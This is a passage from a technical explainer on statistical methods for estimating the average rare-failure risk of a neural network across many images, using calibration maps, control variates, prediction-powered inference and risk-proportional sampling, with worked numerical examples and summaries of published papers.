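With a calibration map, a developer can predict the risk of all 10,000 images and average the predictions. But any average error in the map carries over to the result. If the predictions are 30% too low on average, so is the estimated average risk, and including more images doesn't help. Engineers face the same problem when they replace a slow simulation with a simpler model. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) warns that the result is less accurate, and that its accuracy is typically unknown. The methods it surveys keep running the slow simulation on some inputs, so that the accuracy doesn't depend on the simpler model alone.

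The developer already has the data for such a correction. In this section, a residual is the difference r − f(q) between the reference and the prediction, not the difference between their logarithms. If the 200 calibration images are a random sample of the 10,000 images, their average residual is an unbiased estimate of the average residual of all 10,000.

Suppose the predictions average 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ over all the images. In the calibration set, the predictions average 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the references average 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the predictions are 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ too low on average. Adding this difference to the average over all the images gives a corrected average of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶.

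### The best weight

The developer can also give the predictions a weight w. Let F be the mean prediction over all images, and let f̄ and r̄ be the mean prediction and mean reference in the calibration set. The estimate of the average risk is

A = wF + (r̄ − w f̄).

Setting w = 1 gives the correction above, and setting w = 0 gives the plain average of the references. If the references are unbiased, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed w. The expected value of f̄ over random calibration sets is F, so the two terms with w cancel in expectation, leaving r̄, whose expected value is the average risk.

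The weight affects only the variance. F doesn't depend on which images are in the calibration set, so for n calibration images

Var(A) = (σ_r² − 2wC + w²σ_f²)/n,

where σ_r and σ_f are the standard deviations of the references and predictions across images, and C is their covariance. (Sampling 200 of 10,000 images without replacement reduces this by another 2%.) Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight, w = C/σ_f², which is the slope of the ordinary regression line of references on predictions. Substituting it back gives

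Var(A) = (1 − R²) σ_r²/n,

where R = C/(σ_r σ_f) is the correlation between references and predictions. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%. The prediction is a control variate here, a correlated quantity whose mean the developer knows.

The weight doesn't have to be exact. *Ensemble approximate control variate estimators* (Pham and Gorodetsky, 2021) proves that any weight between zero and twice the best one gives a variance no higher than using the references alone. A weight of 1 can fall outside this range if the predictions are poor. For example, if the predictions have the same variance as the references and a correlation of 0.3 with them, w = 1 raises the variance by 40%, while the best weight, 0.3, lowers it by 9%.

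### Difference and ratio estimators

Survey statisticians developed these corrections long before machine learning. A survey may measure income directly for a few households and have a rough figure, such as a tax record, for every household in the population. The estimator with w = 1 is called the difference estimator in survey statistics, and choosing w by regression gives a simple case of the regression estimator.

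The ratio estimator multiplies instead of adding:

A = F × r̄/f̄.

In the example, the ratio estimator gives 2.0 × 3.1/2.2 = 2.8, in units of 10⁻⁶. It is the same formula as before with w = r̄/f̄. It suits a map whose predictions are all wrong by roughly the same factor. It never gives a negative risk, but the difference estimator can. If the predictions in the calibration set happened to average 3.0 and the references 0.5, the difference estimator would give 2.0 + (0.5 − 3.0) = −0.5.

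The table compares the estimators, assuming standard deviations of 12 for the references, 10 for the predictions and 6 for the residuals. All figures except the weights are in units of 10⁻⁶.

| Estimator | Weight | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| References alone | 0 | 3.1 | 0.85 |
| Difference | 1 | 2.9 | 0.42 |
| Regression | 1.04 | 2.9 | 0.42 |
| Ratio | 1.41 | 2.8 | 0.50 |

The correlation in this example is 0.87. The difference estimator halves the standard error. Achieving the same reduction by simulation alone would require 800 images instead of 200, or 6 × 10⁷ more passes. The ratio estimator is less accurate because its weight is too high. It also has a small bias, about 4% here, because its weight depends on the same images as the correction.

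### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, bring the difference estimator to machine learning and add confidence intervals. They assume a small set of n items with trusted measurements and a separate, much larger set of N items with predictions only. The 95% interval for the mean is

A ± 1.96 √(σ_d²/n + σ_f²/N),

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the residuals. In the example this gives 2.9 ± 0.85, compared with 3.1 ± 1.66 from the references alone. The term with N allows for the large set being a sample itself. If the developer wants the average risk only for these 10,000 images, that term disappears and the interval narrows slightly.

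The interval requires no assumption about how the predictions are made, so a bad map widens the interval but doesn't make it wrong. The map must still be independent of the data, for example because the developer fitted it on other images. The interval also uses a normal approximation, which can be poor when the risks are tiny and uneven.

The developer can also correct the predicted share of images with a risk above 10⁻⁵, by adding the difference between the reference and predicted shares in the calibration set. If the map puts 3% of all images above this limit, and 8 references but 5 predictions are above it among 200 calibration images, the corrected share is 3% + (8 − 5)/200 = 4.5%. Random errors in the references that average to zero don't bias the corrected mean, but they can bias the corrected share by pushing more images over the limit than under it, so each reference has to be accurate.

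If the weight is fixed at 1, poor predictions can make the interval wider than it would be using the references alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore chooses the weight from the data. It reports that the tuned version is essentially never worse than either the untuned correction or the references alone. It also shows that augmented inverse propensity weighting, an established estimator for missing data, is the special case with weight 1/(1 + n/N). With n = 200 simulated images and N = 9,800 others, that weight is 0.98. This weight gives the same result as the difference estimator above, which averages the predictions over all 10,000 images.

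### Why a good map may reduce the variance only slightly

In these formulas, R is the correlation between the risks themselves. Scatter plots of rare failures usually show the logarithms of the risks, and the correlation between those can be very different. In the table, the base-10 logarithms of the predicted risks have a standard deviation of 1, the log residuals are normally distributed, and each prediction is the mean risk of images with the same cheap estimate.

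| Typical error factor of the map | Correlation of log risks | Correlation of risks | Variance left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 6% |
| 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 99.5% |

A map that is typically wrong by a factor of ten still indicates which images are riskier, but it hardly reduces the variance of the average. A few images with very high risks account for most of the variance, and the map doesn't predict their risks closely enough. The best calibrated methods in Wu and Hilton's benchmark were typically wrong by a factor of almost six. If the log residuals were normal, errors of that size would leave about 95% of the variance.

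The correction then removes the bias but leaves an estimate that is too noisy to use. A random calibration set of 200 images gives a relative standard error of about 130% when the typical error factor is 2.7, and about 25% when it is 1.3. The example with a correlation of 0.87 assumed a much narrower spread of risks. The developer can reduce the noise by simulating a larger share of the images with high predicted risks, as long as the formula accounts for the unequal chances of selection.

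A second cheap estimate may also help. The developer could use both the Taylor estimate and the normal fit to the margin as control variates, each with its own weight. El Amri, Mycek and colleagues (2023), in *Multilevel Surrogate-based Control Variates*, prove that adding a control variate never increases the variance if the weights are ideal. Estimated weights add some variance. For M control variates and K independent batches of data, Pham and Gorodetsky put the remaining fraction at

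(1 − R²) × (1 + M/(K − M − 2)).

With one control variate and 20 batches, the second factor is 1.06. With ten control variates it is 2.25, so they would have to remove about 56% of the variance to break even. The formula assumes that batch averages are normally distributed, which would require large batches if a few images dominate the risk.

### Fitting the map and weight on the same images

The developer in the running example has only one set of 200 references, and using the same references to fit the map and to correct it makes the residuals too small. In the extreme case, a curve that passes through all 200 references has residuals of zero, so the correction and its estimated standard error are also zero, however wrong the curve is elsewhere.

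Simpler maps can have the same problem with the correction. The monotone step function replaces each group of references with its average, which leaves their total unchanged. Its mean residual in the calibration set is therefore always zero, and so is the correction. A straight line fitted by least squares to the risks themselves also has a mean residual of zero. The resulting bias is usually small for a line with two parameters and a few hundred images, but it grows with the flexibility of the map.

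Estimating the weight causes a separate bias. The estimate is r̄ + w(F − f̄), and the second term averages to zero only if w doesn't vary with f̄. Suppose f̄ is one unit above F in half of all possible calibration sets, where the fitted weight is 1.2, and one unit below F in the other half, where the fitted weight is 0.8. The second term is −1.2 in the first half and +0.8 in the second, so the estimate is 0.2 units too low on average.

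El Amri and colleagues note that estimating the weight from a separate pilot sample avoids this bias but requires additional compute-intensive simulations, so people generally use the same sample for both the weight and the correction. They list splitting the sample as one remedy. Cross-fitting splits the sample but still uses every reference in the correction.

1. Divide the 200 calibration images at random into five groups of 40.
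2. For each group, fit the map f and the weight w on the other 160 images.
3. Average w·f(q) over the 9,840 images that played no part in that fit, then add the mean of r − w·f(q) over the group's 40 images.
4. Average the five results.

Each of the five results is unbiased because its correction comes from images that didn't influence the map or the weight, so their average is unbiased too. Cross-fitting needs no extra passes, since the developer only repeats the curve fitting. Each map is slightly less accurate than one fitted on all 200 images, which adds a little variance.

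### Control variates within one image

The developer can also use a control variate within the simulation of a single image, where the sample consists of noise draws rather than images. The large network and a model that needs less compute then process the same draws. The second model could be a smaller network or the linear approximation behind the Taylor estimator.

For each draw, let I₀ be 1 if the large network fails and 0 otherwise, and let I₁ be the same for the cheaper model. If p₁ is the cheaper model's failure probability, the estimate of the image's risk is

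mean(I₀) − w [mean(I₁) − p₁].

The developer can estimate p₁ with many extra runs of the model that takes less compute or, for a linear model with two classes, calculate it as Φ(−b). The variance again falls to a fraction 1 − R² of its original value, where R is now the correlation between the two failure indicators.

For rare failures this correlation is usually low. If both models fail with probability p, and a share c of each model's failures occurs on the same draws, the covariance is cp − p² and each variance is p(1 − p). So

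R = (c − p)/(1 − p),

which is practically equal to c when p is small. Two models that share half of their failures have a correlation of 0.5, so the variance falls by only 25%. At a risk of 10⁻⁶, estimating it with a 10% error would take 7.5 × 10⁷ passes instead of 10⁸. Even if the models share 90% of their failures, it takes 1.9 × 10⁷.

Two models can agree closely on ordinary inputs and still share few of their rare failures. If their scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.97, and each model fails when its score passes five standard deviations, they share only about 52% of their failures. The failures lie just beyond the threshold, so a small difference between the scores can make an input a failure for one model but not the other.

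The variance reduction is also small if the model that needs less compute fails too often. If it fails on every draw where the large network fails, but ten times as often overall, the correlation is 0.32 and the variance falls by 10%.

### Using the cheap model to choose where to sample

Multifidelity importance sampling uses a surrogate model to choose test inputs for the large network. The developer runs the surrogate, which takes little compute, many times to find where it fails, fits a new input density h to those failures, and draws from h to test the large network. The developer then weights each failure of the large network by the original density divided by h. The surrogate affects only the choice of h, so its errors don't bias the estimate as long as h gives nonzero density to every input on which the large network fails.

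Pham and Gorodetsky's simplest example shows how much more effective this can be. The input is a single standard normal variable. The slow model fails when the input exceeds 3, with probability 1.35 × 10⁻³, and the fast model fails when it exceeds 2.8, with probability 2.56 × 10⁻³. The table gives the number of slow-model runs each method needs for a 10% error, excluding fast-model runs.

| Method | Costly runs |
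|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 74,000 |
| Cheap model as a control variate | 35,000 |
| Sampling only where the cheap model fails | 89 |

The last method needs so few runs because 53% of the draws above 2.8 are also above 3. Its estimate would be too low if the fast model missed some of the slow model's failures. For example, if the fast model failed only above 3.2, no draws would fall between 3 and 3.2, and the estimate would be about half the true probability. Pham and Gorodetsky fit a mixture of normal distributions to the fast model's failures, which gives every input some chance of being drawn. This makes the estimate unbiased in theory, but the draws can still miss failure regions in practice.

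They also combine the two uses of the cheap model, first choosing h with it and then using its weighted failures as a control variate. The control variate helps only if h fits the cheap model's failures imperfectly. If h covers exactly the inputs on which the cheap model fails, every draw gives the same weighted result for that model, leaving no variation for the control variate to use. In their experiment with the normal variable, the benefit disappeared as h approached this perfect fit.

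The combination can therefore help less than a better choice of h. Suppose the developer draws from all values above 1.6. A control variate with the best weight then halves the variance, but the estimate still needs about 1,900 compute-intensive runs, over twenty times as many as drawing from values above 2.8 without a control variate.

Pham and Gorodetsky also tested the combination on simulations of a bending beam and a loaded plate, with a coarser calculation as the low-fidelity model. The variance was up to 50% lower than with multifidelity importance sampling alone for the same amount of computation. That comparison left out the computation used to fit h, which was the same for every method. For the version that treats the low-fidelity model's mean as known, it also left out the many low-fidelity runs used to estimate that mean in these two tests. The beam failed about once in 850 runs,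 so the experiment doesn't show how large the gain would be for a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

### A cheap probability times a correction factor

*Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (Dubourg, Sudret and Deheeger, 2011) starts from a surrogate, a fast approximation of a slow model. It builds the surrogate by kriging, which fits a smooth random function to a few runs of the slow model and gives a prediction and its uncertainty for every new input. These determine the probability π(x) that the slow model fails at input x. π(x) is close to 0 or 1 where the prediction is nearly certain, and lies in between where the surrogate has little data.

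Engineers usually run a surrogate in place of the costly model, as *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) explains. Here it shapes the sampling density instead. The average of π(x) over the original inputs is the "augmented" failure probability p_a, which requires only the surrogate. Drawing inputs in proportion to π(x) times their original density gives

p = p_a × α, where α is the average over these draws of I(x)/π(x),

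and I(x) is 1 if the costly model fails on x and 0 otherwise. If p_a is 4 × 10⁻⁶ and the draws give α = 0.6, for example, the risk is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The correction factor α plays the same part for one item as r̄/f̄ does in the ratio estimator. For a perfect surrogate it is exactly 1.

The surrogate's uncertainty helps the sample catch some failures that the surrogate misses, because uncertain regions are still sampled. If the surrogate wrongly predicts safety with low uncertainty, π(x) is tiny at the failure and the sample would probably miss it.

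Fitting the surrogate is also harder for images than for most structures. El Amri and colleagues note that surrogates tend to become less accurate as the number of input dimensions grows, and images have thousands. A smaller neural network may be a more practical fast model, but it wouldn't automatically provide a reliable π(x).

### Sparse control variates for driving tests

*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger gain from control variates than the overlap calculation suggests. Its method applies control variates after importance sampling and doesn't use a low-compute model's failures as the control.

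Yang and colleagues simulate a vehicle in the right lane that passes two others in the left lane. The rear one of those two may cut in front of it, and a rear-end crash counts as a failure. Each simulation has up to 201 time steps with seven variables per step, which gives more than 1,400 dimensions, and the other drivers' behaviour follows data from real traffic. For importance sampling, they make dangerous behaviour more likely, but only at critical moments. They don't know in advance how the tested vehicle will react, so they use three simple driver models to judge what is dangerous and mix the three resulting densities.

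Mixing makes the test work for more kinds of vehicle, but it wastes draws on densities that don't suit the vehicle under test. The control variates reduce the resulting variance. If q_j is one of the densities and q is the mixture, the quantity

q_j(x)/q(x) − 1

has a mean of exactly zero when x comes from the mixture, because q_j integrates to 1. The developer can compute it for every test without running another model.

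As a simplified example, suppose half of the tests come from a perfect density that produces only crashes, all with the same weight, and the other half come from a density that never produces a crash. If the crash rate is p, each crash counts as 2p and every other test as 0. The control variate for the perfect density is +1 for each crash and −1 for every other test. Subtracting p times the control variate makes every result equal to p, so the variance is zero.

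Real densities overlap and none is perfect, so Yang and colleagues find the weights by regressing the test results on the control variates. Ten densities and ten seconds of driving would give 10¹⁰² possible combinations of densities over all time steps, so they include only the critical moments, which is why they call the control variates sparse. They run a separate regression for each group of tests with the same number of critical moments. Fitting the weights on the test data introduces a bias, which they describe as usually negligible.

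They counted the tests needed until the half-width of the confidence interval was 30% of the estimated crash rate.

| Method | Tests in one run | Average over 200 reshuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.21 × 10⁸ | 1.20 × 10⁸ |
| Importance sampling | 6.76 × 10⁶ | 8.71 × 10⁶ |
| Importance sampling with sparse control variates | 5.92 × 10⁵ | 1.29 × 10⁶ |

In the single run, the control variates reduced the number of tests by a factor of 11.4. The average over reshuffled results was a factor of 6.8, which is more reliable because the stopping point depends on the order of the results. At a 90% confidence level, plain sampling would require about 30 crashes to reach this precision, so the crash rate was roughly 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

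In these tests, the vehicle followed the same rules as one of the three driver models. Yang and colleagues repeated the evaluation for 12 settings of one vehicle parameter, and the average gain was 10.1-fold. The gain was smallest for the setting that matched the driver model. Importance sampling was less efficient for mismatched vehicles, and the control variates recovered part of the lost efficiency. For a version of the vehicle that other researchers had calibrated on real driving data, the gain was 7.3-fold.

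All of these vehicles used variants of one car-following formula, so the gain could differ for a neural network. To use the method, the developer only needs to know the sampling densities. For an image, the developer could centre one normal distribution on the nearest failure point for each rival class, sample from the mixture, and compute the control variates without extra passes. Control variates cannot find failure regions, but this would leave more of the 100,000-pass budget for finding them.

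## Choosing which items to simulate and how precisely

The corrections so far assume that the developer draws the 200 calibration images at random and measures each one precisely. But the developer can choose which images to simulate and how many passes to run on each. When a few images account for most of the risk, these choices affect accuracy far more than the choice of a difference, ratio or regression estimator.

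### Bias, residuals and simulation noise

Suppose the developer starts with F, the mean prediction over all images, and adds a share λ of the mean residual in the calibration set. Setting λ = 0 leaves the map uncorrected, and λ = 1 applies the full correction. The error then depends on

- b, the bias of the map, which is the average of true risk minus prediction over all images
- v, the variance of that difference from one image to another
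- t/m, the variance of the simulation noise within one image, where m is the size of the run (such as its number of particles) and t is a constant.

If the simulation noise averages to zero, the mean residual of n random images has an expected value of b and a variance of (v + t/m)/n. Adding a share λ of it leaves a bias of (1 − λ)b, so the mean squared error is

(1 − λ)²b² + λ²(v + t/m)/n.

The full correction removes the first term but makes the second as large as possible. The uncorrected map is therefore more accurate if b² is below (v + t/m)/n, or in other words if

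n < (v + t/m)/b².

In the earlier example where the predictions averaged 2.0, the residuals had a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 6, all in units of 10⁻⁶. If 0.9 were the true bias, the limit would be 44 images. With 20 images, the map's error would be 0.9 without the correction, 1.3 with the full correction, and 0.75 with about a third of it.

The developer doesn't know b, and 20 images are too few to measure it. Using the map uncorrected makes sense only if other evidence bounds its bias, such as results from an earlier version of the same network. The calculation also assumes that the developer fitted the map on other images, because fitting it on the same 20 would add fitting error.

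*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that tuning the weight on the predictions is guaranteed to do no harm only when the calibration set is large. With n measured items, the tuned estimate beats the measurements alone only if the correlation between measurements and predictions exceeds a threshold that depends on n. For normally distributed data, Pham and Gorodetsky's formula for estimated weights gives a threshold of 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 images and 0.07 for 200.

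### Uniform draws from an idealised population

We can illustrate how large these errors can be with an infinite population of images whose log risks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. The log residuals are independent of the predictions and normal with a standard deviation of 1, so the log predictions have a variance of 9 − 1 = 8. The map has no bias, and the simulations have no noise. If the median risk is 10⁻⁸, the mean risk is e^4.5 ≈ 90 times as high, or about one in a million.

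Most of this risk comes from very few images. Weighting a normal distribution of log risks by the risks themselves gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean higher by the variance, which here is 9, or three standard deviations. The riskiest 1% of images start 2.33 standard deviations above the original mean, which is 0.67 below the new mean, so they account for Φ(0.67), or about 75%, of the average risk.

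If log risks have variance s², the variance of the risks divided by their squared mean is e^(s²) − 1. For s = 3 this is 8,102, so an estimate from one randomly drawn image has an error of √8,102, or 90, times the mean. Averaging 200 images divides the error by √200, leaving it at 6.4 times the mean.

The best linear control variate reduces the variance to a fraction 1 − R². Since f is the mean risk of images with the same cheap estimate, R² is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the risks:

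R² = (e⁸ − 1)/(e⁹ − 1) = 0.37.

This leaves 63% of the variance and 80% of the error, or about 510%.

Half of the average risk comes from images more than three standard deviations above the median, about one image in 740. Three-quarters of random samples of 200 images contain none of these and usually give an estimate that is much too low. Occasionally a sample includes one and gives an estimate that is far too high. An error of 510% therefore does not mean that the estimate is typically six times too high.

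In this population, the uncorrected map is more accurate even with 200 calibration images. If the developer fits a straight line to the logs of 200 random images, the height of the line is uncertain by about 7%, and the estimated spread of the residuals adds 5%. The slope adds the most uncertainty, about 20%, because the images that account for the risk lie about eight log units above the average image. The total error is about 22%. But this holds only if the line stays straight up to the riskiest images, and a random calibration set contains too few of those to check.

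An estimate of zero has an error of 100%, so by the same measure it would also beat the corrected estimate. The real problem is how the developer chose the images.

### Drawing images in proportion to predicted risk

The developer can instead simulate the images that the map considers risky more often, and then reweight the results.

1. Compute the predicted risk f of every image, and the average F of these predictions.
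2. Draw n images, giving each image a chance proportional to f on every draw.
3. Simulate the drawn images and divide each reference r by its prediction f.
4. Estimate the average risk as F times the average of these ratios.

This estimate is unbiased if every image with a risk above zero also has a prediction above zero. With N images, one draw picks a given image with probability f/(NF). Multiplying this probability by r/f and summing over all images gives the mean reference divided by F, and step 4 multiplies by F to recover the mean reference. The method resembles the ratio estimator, but it averages the ratios of single images instead of dividing one average by another.

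In the idealised population, the ratio r/f depends only on the log residual, which has a variance of 1. The ratio's relative variance is therefore e − 1 = 1.72, and 200 draws give an error of √(1.72/200), or about 9%. The spread of the risks no longer affects the result, because a risky image is more likely to be sampled and gets less weight when it is.

| Choice of images | Relative variance for one image | Error with 200 images | Images needed for 10% error |
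|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, references alone | 8,102 | 640% | 810,000 |
| Uniform, best linear control variate | 5,122 | 510% | 512,000 |
| In proportion to predicted risk | 1.72 | 9% | 172 |

The images drawn this way also take fewer rounds of splitting to simulate, because their risks are higher. A typical one has a risk about e⁸, or roughly 3,000, times the median. If the median is 10⁻⁸, its risk is about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

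Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, developed the general form of this method for costly labels, such as human judgements. They measure an item with a probability that depends on how uncertain the predictive model is about it, and divide its residual by that probability. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give the best choice, which is a probability proportional to

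√E[(r − f)² | item],

the typical size of the residual for items of that kind. If the log residuals have the same spread everywhere, this is proportional to f. If the map is less accurate for rare failures, the developer should draw those images more often than their predicted risk suggests. For example, if s is 0.5 for common failures and 2 for rare ones, an image with a rare failure should be about 14 times as likely to enter the sample as its predicted risk alone would imply.

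With 10,000 images and this spread of risks, drawing in proportion to f would pick some images several times. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derive a rule that avoids this. They measure every item whose expected prediction error is above a threshold, and sample the others in proportion to that error. In the running example, the developer would simulate roughly the 50 images with the highest predictions, which account for more than half of the predicted risk, and draw the other 150 from the rest. This would roughly halve the 9% error.

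### Images wrongly rated safe

Drawing images in proportion to predicted risk makes the result dangerously dependent on the map. Suppose 9,999 of the 10,000 images have an average risk of 10⁻⁶, and the map predicts them well. The last image has a risk of 10⁻², but the map predicts 10⁻¹⁰ because the low-compute estimate missed the failure region. This one image doubles the average risk to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

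The chance that any of 200 draws picks the image is about two in a million, so almost every calibration set gives the developer an estimate near 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with a standard error of about 9%. If a draw did pick the image, its ratio of 10⁸ would raise the estimated average risk to 0.5. The estimate is unbiased but almost always too low, as in importance sampling with a missed failure region.

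The usual remedy is to make some of the draws uniform. If a quarter of them are, an image's chance on each draw is g/N, where

g = 0.75 f/F + 0.25,

and the estimate becomes F plus the average of (r − f)/g. No residual can then have a weight above 4. In the idealised population, this raises the error from 9.3% to at most 10.7%.

Uniform draws limit how much a badly misjudged image can distort the estimate, but they probably won't include it. With 50 uniform draws among 10,000 images, the developer has a 0.5% chance of picking the misjudged image in the example. If that happened, the estimate would rise to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the true average but 1/2,500 of what it would be without the mixing. Uniform draws are better at revealing errors that affect many images. If the map wrongly rates 1% of images safe, 50 uniform draws have a 39% chance of including at least one of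 them, and 500 draws have a 99% chance.

Li and colleagues also consider a geometric mixture, which draws items in proportion to their predictions raised to a power a between 0 and 1. In the idealised population, this multiplies the error by exp(4(1 − a)²). With a = 0.75, the error is about 12%, slightly worse than with the uniform quarter. The protection is also much weaker, since an image rated at 10⁻¹⁰ becomes about 20 times as likely to enter the sample, compared with 2,500 times for the uniform quarter.

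Li and colleagues show that this danger arises in practice. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from Pew survey data, using a model deliberately trained on little data. Because the model's uncertainty estimates were poor, focusing interviews on people with high estimated uncertainty gave a less accurate and much more variable result than choosing people at random. A mixture of the two did better than either. To choose the mixture, they fit a second function that predicts each item's squared residual, then search for the share of uniform sampling that would minimise the variance. Since this function may also be wrong, they can instead minimise the variance under the worst error within a set limit, which moves the choice closer to uniform sampling. Their proof that the mixture is never worse than either extreme applies to large samples.

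*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) reports a simulation in which such a procedure chose a median uniform share of 75% for uncertainty-based sampling, while the paper's own sampling rule was stable without much mixing. According to the paper, tuning the share requires a measured pilot sample, and a small or unrepresentative one can give a noisy result. For rare failures, a random pilot sample would seldom contain the images that matter most, so a share fixed in advance, such as a quarter, is probably safer than one tuned on 20 or 50 images.

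### Many rough simulations or a few precise ones

The developer must also decide how precisely to simulate each image. Suppose an image costs c₀ + c₁m passes, where c₀ is a fixed cost, such as tuning the size of the random steps, and c₁ is the cost of each particle. A budget of B passes then pays for n = B/(c₀ + c₁m) images, and the variance of the estimate is

(v + t/m)/n = (v + t/m)(c₀ + c₁m)/B.

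Multiplying out the brackets gives vc₀ + tc₁ + vc₁m + tc₀/m, all divided by B. Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when vc₁ = tc₀/m², so the best size is

m = √(c₀t/(c₁v)).

The total budget does not appear in this formula, so a developer with more computing power should simulate more images and leave the size of each run unchanged.

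For images drawn in proportion to predicted risk, v is 1.72 in the idealised population. We can find t for the Last Particle version of splitting, whose relative variance at a risk of 10⁻⁶ is about 13.8/m. This noise multiplies a ratio whose mean square is e, so t is 13.8e, or about 37.5. The running example uses 100,000 passes per image. If that covers 1,000 particles, each particle takes 100 passes, and a run with 100 particles takes 10,000. Ignoring the fixed compute, the developer can compare two ways of using the same 2 × 10⁷ passes.

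| Images | Particles per image | v | t/m | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 1.72 | 0.04 | 9.4% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1.72 | 0.38 | 3.2% |

Each rough reference has a relative error of about 37%, but this hardly matters because the predictions are usually off by more. The precise simulations use 90% of their passes to reduce the reference error, which was already smaller than the prediction error.

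Even smaller runs would improve the result only slightly. With a fixed overhead of 1,000 passes per image, the formula gives m = 15, but the approximation 13.8/m underestimates the variance for so few particles. With the exact variance, the best number is about 25. Using 25 particles would give an error of 2.6%, compared with 3.4% for 100 particles with the same overhead. A more accurate map justifies longer runs. If the map is typically wrong by a factor of only 1.25, v falls to 0.05 and the formula gives 54 particles.

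The 100 passes per particle allow only about seven random steps for each move, while Tit and colleagues typically use 50. With 50 steps, the same budget would cover 200 runs of about 145 particles each, with an error of about 10%, or 2,000 runs of about 14 particles each, with an error of about 6%. Simulating more images would still be better, but by a smaller margin.

Taking fewer steps to save passes is riskier than using fewer particles, because averaging over more images doesn't remove the bias caused by poor mixing. If each run gives 80% of the true risk, the average over 2,000 images is still 20% too low.

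Rough references are still unsuitable for estimating the share of images above a limit. If the developer fits the map to the logarithms of the references, the map will also be about 7% too low, because the logarithm of a noisy reference is on average below the logarithm of the true risk. The correction removes this error from the estimate of average risk because it uses the references themselves rather than their logarithms.

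### How many cheap estimates and references to buy

The developer also has to divide the budget between cheap estimates and references. The 2025 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues solves this for items drawn at random from a large population. With c_g as the cost of a cheap estimate, c_h as the cost of a reference, V as the variance of the references, and D as the mean squared difference between reference and prediction, the best share of items to simulate is

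√((c_g/c_h) × D/(V − D)).

If D is almost as large as V, the predictions are useless and the developer should simulate every item. In the running example, a prediction takes 1/1,000 as much compute as a reference, and D/(V − D) is 1.72 in the idealised population, so the best share of items to simulate is about 4%. With the same budget, that means about 4,900 predictions and 205 references instead of 10,000 and 200. The variance would fall by only about 1%, so the exact division hardly matters here. A developer who wants the average risk of 10,000 particular images still needs a prediction for each of them.

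*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a formula for how many measurements a study needs when the pool of predictions is fixed. A power analysis calculates in advance how much data a study needs to detect an effect of a given size with a given probability, called the power. With a large pool, the required number of measurements falls by about the same fraction as the variance, R². The paper tests the formula on three medical datasets with a target of 80% power.

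| Quantity to estimate | R² of the best model | Measurements without predictions | Measurements with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the shares of two cell types | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | below 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

The saving in the first row is less than 98% because the pool contained only 500 further cells, which left the average prediction uncertain. The melanoma result is the most relevant to rare failures because only 1.8% of the images showed a melanoma. The best model gave a melanoma a higher score than a harmless mark 83% of the time, yet it reduced the number of measurements by just 3%. By the paper's formula, even a test that classified 95% of melanomas and 95% of harmless marks correctly would save only 23%, because at such a low rate most of its alarms would be false.

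Chen and colleagues drew the images to measure at random, a design that works badly in the idealised population. They found their formula less accurate for samples below about 25 and for small samples of strongly skewed data. With log-normal outcomes, the predicted power differed from the simulated power by up to 14 percentage points. Drawing images in proportion to predicted risk makes planning easier, because the developer then averages ratios, which vary much less than the risks. The developer can estimate v from a small pilot sample drawn in the same way, and needs about v/δ² images for a relative error of δ.

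### When to stop improving the predictions

The developer can use a simulation either to improve the map or to correct its average. Peherstorfer and colleagues call the first use adaptation and the second fusion. With cross-fitting, the developer can use the same images for both, but may still want to choose the early images to improve the map and the later ones to correct its average.

Engineers who estimate the failure probability of a single design face the same choice. In *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Booth and Renganathan (2025) first train a surrogate that also estimates its own uncertainty. They choose training inputs near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and use a rule to decide when to stop.

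1. Draw a large fixed sample of M inputs from the original distribution.
2. After every tenth run of the slow simulation, use the surrogate to estimate the failure probability α from this sample.
3. Compare the change since the last estimate with √(α(1 − α)/M), the random error that the sample would have even with a perfect surrogate.
4. Stop training after two successive changes below this limit, provided that the runs have produced at least ten failures.

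They use the remaining runs on the inputs in the sample with the most uncertain predictions, and replace those predictions with the true results.

On four test functions with failure probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ and budgets of 150 to 600 runs, training always stopped before the budget ran out. The two-stage design was more accurate than spending every run on training, except on the simplest function, where the two were about equally accurate. Importance sampling with the same surrogates gave estimates that were right on average but varied widely between repetitions. In a simulation of air flowing around a wing, where each run takes nearly half an hour, Booth and Renganathan allowed 500 runs and ran the whole procedure twice. Training stopped after 180 and 160 runs, and the final estimates were 3.37 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.43 × 10⁻⁴. This agreement is encouraging, but the true value is unknown.

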